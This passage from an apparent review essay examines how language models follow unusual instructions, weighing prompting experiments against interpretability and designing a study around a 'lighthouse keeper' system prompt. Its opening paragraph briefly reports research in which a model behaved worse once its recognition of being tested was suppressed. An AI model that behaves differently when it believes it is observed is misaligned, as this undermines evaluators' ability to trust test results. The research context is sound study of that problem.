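Some steering results have a simpler explanation even when the steering direction is right. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed signs that a model had recognised a test, the model behaved worse. The invited review points out that the suppression may have worked by preventing the model from writing that it was in a test, since what a model writes affects what it does next.

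### Has prompting taught us more?

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that researchers undervalue the simplest method, which is to change the prompt in a controlled way and observe what the model does. They distinguish this from prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording gives the best score. A claim such as "adding 'let's think step by step' improves accuracy on maths problems" is easy to test and could be shown to be false without looking inside the model.

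Supporters of prompting as a research method point first to what it has revealed. Researchers used it to discover that models can learn a task from a few examples and that they solve more problems when they write out their reasoning. Prompting is also the basis of constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Supporters argue that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already had, and that it has often started from observations of behaviour. For instance, researchers noticed that models copy repeated text before they identified the attention heads involved.

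Holtzman and Tan also argue that researchers can establish causes without experimenting on a model's internals. Changing a sentence and observing the answer is an intervention, just as changing an activation is. This method works on models of any size and on behaviour too complex for anyone to trace through a network. It can also give clues about where an ability came from. For example, GPT-4 could decode ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places but had trouble encoding text with them, and it did best with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online.

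A misplaced comma in a prompt can change a model's answer. This brittleness is the usual objection to studying models through prompts, but Holtzman and Tan consider it a discovery about the model. Correct punctuation may have appeared alongside correct answers in the training text, and the model may have learned the association. Holtzman and Tan add that the only completely faithful explanation of an answer would be the entire computation, which nobody could use.

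Most of this is persuasive. Prompting experiments revealed how poorly models follow system messages and how quickly compliance falls as demands pile up. But the argument from the record compares discovering an effect with explaining one. "Let's think step by step" revealed that written reasoning helps, but not why. Interpretability has also produced surprises, such as the finding that Claude had chosen a rhyme before starting the line that would end with it.

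A prompting experiment establishes a cause, but often a vague one. Adding a sentence to a prompt changes its length, tone and vocabulary as well as its meaning, and any of these could matter. Researchers can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time, but they may still be unable to separate two mechanisms that respond alike to every prompt they try. Holtzman and Tan grant that interpretability is better at finding such small differences, including the one between the clock and the pizza. They could fairly add that different mechanisms usually lead to some difference in behaviour, such as different mistakes on long sums. That doesn't help in the aquarium example, where the instruction changes the activations but not the copied sentence.

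Holtzman and Tan see a continuing role for interpretability. They compare prompting to psychology and interpretability to neuroscience, and suggest that prompting should find regularities for internal analysis to explain. Barez and colleagues take a similar view in their survey of interpretability, and discuss how behavioural and internal methods can work together. They consider it unclear whether current interpretability tools are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Features from sparse autoencoders can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, and the field still lacks a standard way of evaluating its claims, so they propose one. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding could create false confidence when these tools are used for safety.

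It would help to compare every interpretability tool with a simple method that uses only the text. One reader of the invited review did this for the Jacobian lens, using a model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting these cases, and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

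## What experiments would tell the explanations apart?

An experiment can tell two explanations apart only if they predict different results. Some explanations of how models follow unusual instructions may never make conflicting predictions, because they answer different questions and could all be true.

### Which explanations compete?

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can explain a system that processes information. The computational level is about the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level is about the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may add them digit by digit with carrying, and it may use gears or a chip. These explanations are compatible because they describe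 the same register at different levels.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply these levels to language models. The Bayesian account mainly concerns what a model computes, which is how likely each latent concept is given the prompt. The record that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found at the end of an instruction is part of the mechanism. Both can be true, so finding such a record doesn't count against the Bayesian account. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point that behaviour can match Bayesian inference even if nothing inside the system applies Bayes' rule. The log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues even covers both prompts and steering. The weight-update account needn't compete with the Bayesian account either, since a model could approximate Bayesian inference through something like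 gradient descent.

Analysis at the computational level can also produce predictions. Developers train models to predict text, so Ku and colleagues expect models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The lighthouse keeper might be more reliable with "eight bells", a familiar phrase, than with "five bells".

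Other explanations do conflict. Deleting "You are the keeper of a lighthouse logbook" should change the model's advice on unrelated subjects, such as investments, if the model selects a character, but not if it handles each demand separately.

A second conflict is over what happens when researchers delete one of the five demands, such as the demand to open with the wind direction. If the model infers a single task from all five, it has less evidence for the logbook after the deletion, so compliance with the other four should fall. (With the made-up odds used earlier, going from five demands to four cut the belief in the logbook from 51% to 20%.) If the demands compete for limited capacity, compliance should rise.

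### A table of predictions

The table gives a natural prediction from each explanation for six comparisons. An explanation's supporters might make different predictions in some cells, which is fine if they make them before the experiment.

| Explanation | Paraphrase | Shuffled order | One demand removed | Neutral text added | Base against post-trained model | Unrequested side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
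| Surface pattern matching | Rarer wording works worse | Unusual order works worse | Depends on how familiar the rest is | Little change | Small gap once it is clear that an answer comes next | Stock phrases from logbooks |
| Task inference | Little change | Little change | Compliance with the others falls | Little change | Small gap once it is clear that an answer comes next | Usual features of the inferred task |
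| Temporary learning | Little change | Later demands may count more | Mainly that demand is lost | Little change | Unclear | Habits that spread, as after narrow training |
| Character selection | Little change if the person is the same | Little change | Removing the keeper changes unrelated answers | Little change | Both can play the keeper | Many, and they suit a keeper |
| General instruction-following mechanism | Little change | Little change | Others stay the same, or improve if capacity is limited | Little change | Large gap | Few |
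| Accidental effects of wording | Large, erratic changes | Large, erratic changes | Erratic changes | Erratic changes | No consistent pattern | Some, unrelated to the meaning |

Different explanations often predict the same result for an experiment, so researchers have to compare each explanation's predictions across all the experiments with the results. For example, if a model complied equally well with every paraphrase of an instruction, that would rule out only surface matching and accidents of wording.

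### Evidence on some of the predictions

Kutomanov's figures on reworded IFEval tasks come from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), in which Dong, Zhang and colleagues wrote ten related versions of each of 541 tasks. Some versions only changed the wording, some added a harmless extra demand, and some changed a detail such as the number of words. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks and all ten versions of about 78%. If it had failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten for only 66% of tasks ($0.959^{10}$). Its failures therefore clustered on certain tasks, which suggests that the difficulty lay partly in the tasks and not only in how they happened to be worded. Weaker models were less consistent. With Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers fail.

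A model may also perform consistently across paraphrases because it was trained on them. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the accuracy of early Nemotron models varied by up to 15 percentage points between phrasings of the same question. The developers then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture in which 75% of these prompts had varied wording, and the variation in accuracy roughly halved. So consistency across paraphrases is weak evidence that a model has inferred the underlying task.

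The order of demands matters more than most rows of the table predict. *Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven demands each and put every set in 12 different orders. It rated each kind of demand's difficulty by how often the models failed it. Llama-3-8B met 53% of the demands when the easiest came first and 61% when the hardest came first. Compliance with demands to use a particular language rose from 28% to 67%, while compliance with demands about content fell from 81% to 75%. When the demands arrived one message at a time, the two Llama-3 models improved by about 25 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a process that favours the latest demands. But the experiment changed both the position of each demand and what came before it, so it can't show which mattered.

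The effect of length is hard to test on its own because results depend on what text is added. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse even when the extra text was only whitespace. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length is the cause, at least when the task is to find a fact. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed at 96–100% with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text but fell to 11–21% when the added text was statements in the same format as the fact. On a test of general knowledge, about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text lowered the same model's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, but whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. Liu's models were small, but *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found that success rates hardly changed when repeated sentences such as "The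 grass is green" more than doubled the length of each item.

The best length control is therefore readable text that contains no rules and is unrelated to the sea. Repeating the instruction is riskier, because the model might treat the repetition as evidence. Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of Transformer on texts that differed only in how repeated instructions were related. Depending on the training text, the network learned to treat repetitions as one piece of evidence or several.

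### When a ban on commas shortens the answer

The clearest evidence on unrequested side effects comes from an experiment that involves no character. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things or give advice, and added a small restriction such as "Do not use any commas in your response". The models usually complied, but their answers became much less thorough. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge rated answers written under the comma ban lower for comprehensiveness, by 27% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Across three models and eight such bans, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the ordinary ones. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers came from which prompt, also found that information had been lost.

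The models did better when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the ban, keeping 59–96% of the original length. The bans had small and inconsistent effects on base models, and the Qwen base model's answers improved slightly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that post-training ties good answers to a narrow set of templates, which the bans disrupt. This is plausible, although the base models' answers were worse to begin with and so had less room to get worse.

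Side effects therefore support character selection only if they fit the kind of person who would follow the instruction. A model that knew less when told to avoid commas would not support it, since nobody thinks that people who avoid commas know less. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) offer a useful method in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. They kept the inputs fixed and measured whether prompts moved the answers in a particular direction, such as towards judging that two sentences contradict each other, and not just how much the answers changed.

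### Setting up a study of the lighthouse instruction

One study could test most of the table. Its questions should make it possible for the model to break every demand, which the questions used with safety prompts apparently did not. For example, an answer to "How many days will it rain in Porto next week, and why?" would be about the future, include a small number and probably use the word "because". Since ship's bells stop at eight, the questions should not call for larger numbers, and the scoring rule should state how to write numbers up to eight. A separate set of questions about holidays, investments and emails would measure side effects.

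Researchers would use some questions to develop the prompts and the scoring, and keep the rest unseen until the final test. Before that test, they would publish predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, they could predict that a judge who compares the answers side by side will call the keeper's holiday suggestions quieter at least 65% of the time, rather than just that the keeper's personality will show.

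Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, carried out much of this procedure. They work for PointFive, which has a commercial interest in AI costs, but they fixed their hypotheses and thresholds in advance and kept 8 of their 24 coding tasks for a final test. Asking for several approaches made six open models use 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens, with no reliable gain in success. Restating the task at greater length had almost no effect on cost, so the extra reasoning came from what the prompt asked for, not its length. On hard tasks, asking for several approaches seemed to raise success by 4.8 points, but the gain shrank to 0.4 points when they checked it on held-out runs.

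For the lighthouse instruction, 26 versions of the system prompt would cover the table:

- the original instruction (1 version)
- paraphrases that keep all five demands (10)
- the hardest demand first, and the hardest last (2)
- one demand removed, with a neutral sentence of equal length in its place (5)
- the original with a neutral paragraph added (1)
- a racing driver in place of the keeper (1)
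- each demand alone (5)
- no instruction (1)

Researchers would score each demand separately. A program can check for "because", the wind direction and the bells. A person or a judge model, not told which prompt produced the answer, has to decide whether it describes the past and sounds like a keeper. Judge models need checking too, because two of them agreed only weakly in Weinberger and Hozez's study, with a score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring answers one at a time can also miss a loss of quality. On Llama-3.1-8B, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a 3.5% drop that way and a 23% drop with side-by-side comparisons.

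The kind of failure can also help tell the explanations apart. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives models instructions that conflict with the usual goal of a familiar task and checks whether they do the usual task anyway. If the keeper fails to describe the past, surface pattern matching predicts that it will give an ordinary forecast, because a forecast usually follows such questions.

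The study needs open-weight models from several families, such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, each in a base and a post-trained version. Base models would first receive a few ordinary question-and-answer pairs to make it clear that an answer comes next, and the post-trained models should receive the same pairs to keep the comparison fair. The pairs shouldn't follow any of the lighthouse rules.

### How many answers are enough?

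Suppose that removing a demand raises compliance with another from 60% to 75%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of answers in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With $p_1 = 0.60$ and $p_2 = 0.75$,

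$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.1875)}{0.0225} \approx 149$$

so about 150 answers per condition are enough. Testing five demands gives chance five opportunities to produce a false alarm. Cutting the risk to 1% for each demand replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and raises the number to about 222. With 225 questions, the 26 versions require 5,850 answers per model, or 46,800 for four base models and their four post-trained versions. Small differences need far more data. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 answers per condition even at the 5% level.

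The formula assumes independent answers. Ten answers to each of 15 questions also make 150, but a model that fails on a question once will probably fail on it again. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, those 150 answers give only as much information as $150/(1 + 9 \times 0.3)$, or about 41, independent ones. It is much better to collect one answer to each of 150 questions. Using the same questions for every version of the prompt helps, as long as the analysis compares the answers question by question.

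Changes in answer length could also mimic the effect. A model with a 2% chance of writing "because" at each suitable place will avoid the word in 55% of answers with 30 such places, and in 74% of answers with 15. Halving the length of the answers therefore raises the share without the word by about 19 points, more than the 15-point difference the study is designed to detect. Researchers should report how often the word occurs per 100 words as well as the share of answers without it.

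### What the results would mean

Removing one demand at a time would be the most informative experiment. If compliance with the remaining demands falls, that supports task inference and counts against separate handling. If it rises, the demands were competing, which supports a general mechanism with limited capacity. If it stays the same, that supports a mechanism that treats demands separately. The result could differ between demands. For example, removing the keeper might reduce the use of ship's bells, which suit a keeper, without affecting compliance with the ban on "because".

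The results would support character selection if the keeper and the racing driver change the holiday and investment advice in the directions predicted for each, and would count against it if both give the same advice as the ordinary assistant. A likely result is that the first sentence changes the advice while the rules work equally well with either character. Character selection would then explain the traits, but the rules would need a different explanation.

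Chance alone would make the compliance rates of the ten paraphrases vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If the rates vary much more than this, the wording matters. Researchers could then check whether paraphrases with lower perplexity work better, which would support the surface pattern matching explanation. If the differences follow no pattern and don't carry over to other models, that would support the explanation that they are accidental effects.

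If the base models comply nearly as well as the post-trained ones, that is evidence against the idea that post-training creates a general mechanism. If only the post-trained models comply, that is evidence for it, although task inference could still be the explanation if post-training mainly changed the probabilities the model assigns to different tasks.

None of these results would do much to support or weaken the temporary learning account, because its supporters have said so little about instructions without examples. A better test, suggested earlier, is whether a single fixed patch to the parameters can replace the instruction. Researchers could fit the patch on half of the questions and try it on the other half. The account would be supported if the keeper still appeared, and weakened if every question needed its own patch.

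### What would count as a successful internal explanation?

Behaviour can't show whether the model keeps a separate record of each demand. To look for one, researchers could average the activations at the end of the instruction with a demand present, then subtract the average with the neutral sentence in its place. The result is a candidate direction $d$, scaled to length one. To remove the record from activations $x$, they would set the component along $d$ to its usual value $m$ in runs without the demand:

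$$x' = x - (x \cdot d - m)\,d$$

To transplant it, they would add the missing amount to a run without the instruction. The direction would explain compliance with the demand if it met six conditions:

1. Removing it from runs with the full instruction lowers compliance with that demand.
2. Transplanting it into runs without the instruction raises compliance.
3. Both effects are larger than those of random directions of equal size. A worthless candidate would beat 99 random directions by luck only once in 100 attempts.
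4. The other demands and the fluency of the answers stay mostly unaffected.
5. The effects hold for paraphrases and questions that played no part in finding the direction.
6. The strength of the record predicts which new answers will fail, and does so better than a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt.

Separate studies have carried out several of these steps. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did the transplant, and they trained and tested their probe on 200 rewordings of each instruction in their paired tasks. They also found that layers work in combination, which affects how to test the first condition. If removing the record from one layer has no effect, researchers should try removing it from several layers together before they reject it.

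*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control than random directions. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the researchers disrupted either the 0.1% of neurons most involved in tasks from the same domain or a matched set from other domains. In every model, accuracy fell more when they disrupted the same-domain neurons. For the lighthouse instruction, the equivalent control is to transplant the record for "because" and check whether it makes the model open with the wind.

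The fifth condition may be the hardest to meet. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of components responsible for a behaviour, in different versions of the same task. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions did each version's circuit also work on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. A mechanism found with one wording of the lighthouse instruction might therefore explain only that wording.

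In the sixth condition, researchers should predict failures to follow the lighthouse instruction among answers to the same version of the prompt, where detecting the demand can't help. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that a probe could predict the length of an answer before the model wrote it, explaining 51–94% of the variation in length in post-trained models. They take this as evidence that the model plans a short answer in advance. But their prompts mixed ordinary questions with versions that banned commas or "the". A probe that only detected the ban would also predict length well, and it would do best in the models whose answers shrank the most. They found this same pattern.

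### What the internal results would mean

If each demand has its own direction, and removing that direction affects only that demand, this would be evidence that the model handles the demands separately. Lower compliance with all five demands after removing a single direction, with the answers still fluent, would instead point to a general mechanism. *Weight Patching* (2026) suggests a mixture. Six instruction-following tasks had a similar organisation from early to late layers but shared few neurons and attention heads. When the researchers restored 2,000 neurons located for one task, that task usually recovered the most.

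Suppose instead that transplanting the keeper's record makes the model mention the wind and ship's bells, although the prompt contains no rules about either. This would support both character selection and task inference, and count against separate handling. To distinguish between the first two, researchers could transplant the record for the bells rule. If the model then also gives quieter holiday advice, the rule has brought in the character. If the model only produces more features of a logbook, the rule has brought in the task.

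Some results would count against the internal explanation. The candidate direction fails if random directions work equally well. If it changes behaviour but can't predict the model's failures, it may be a good way to control the model without being how the model normally follows the instruction. Neither result would refute the Bayesian account, which doesn't specify a mechanism.

### What researchers can't do with closed models

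Outside researchers can run most of the behavioural part of the study on closed models, but they can't test for side effects of post-training, because companies rarely release the base model. They also can't remove or transplant a record, because that requires access to the activations. Ku and colleagues compare this position to that of psychologists before modern neuroscience.

Even the behavioural results are harder to interpret. Weinberger and Hozez had to leave Claude Sonnet 5 out of their analysis of reasoning because its reasoning text came back empty. The software around a model may also add long instructions. In their study, the coding tool Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text as a simpler tool, so the lighthouse instruction would be a small part of what the model received. Researchers can avoid some of this added text by calling the model directly, but they can't rule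 out text or filters that the company adds on its side.

If a closed model responded to all 26 versions in the same way as an open model with a known mechanism, that would be fairly weak evidence that the two work alike, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The company could settle the matter by running the removal and transplant tests itself, or by giving outside researchers enough access to run them.
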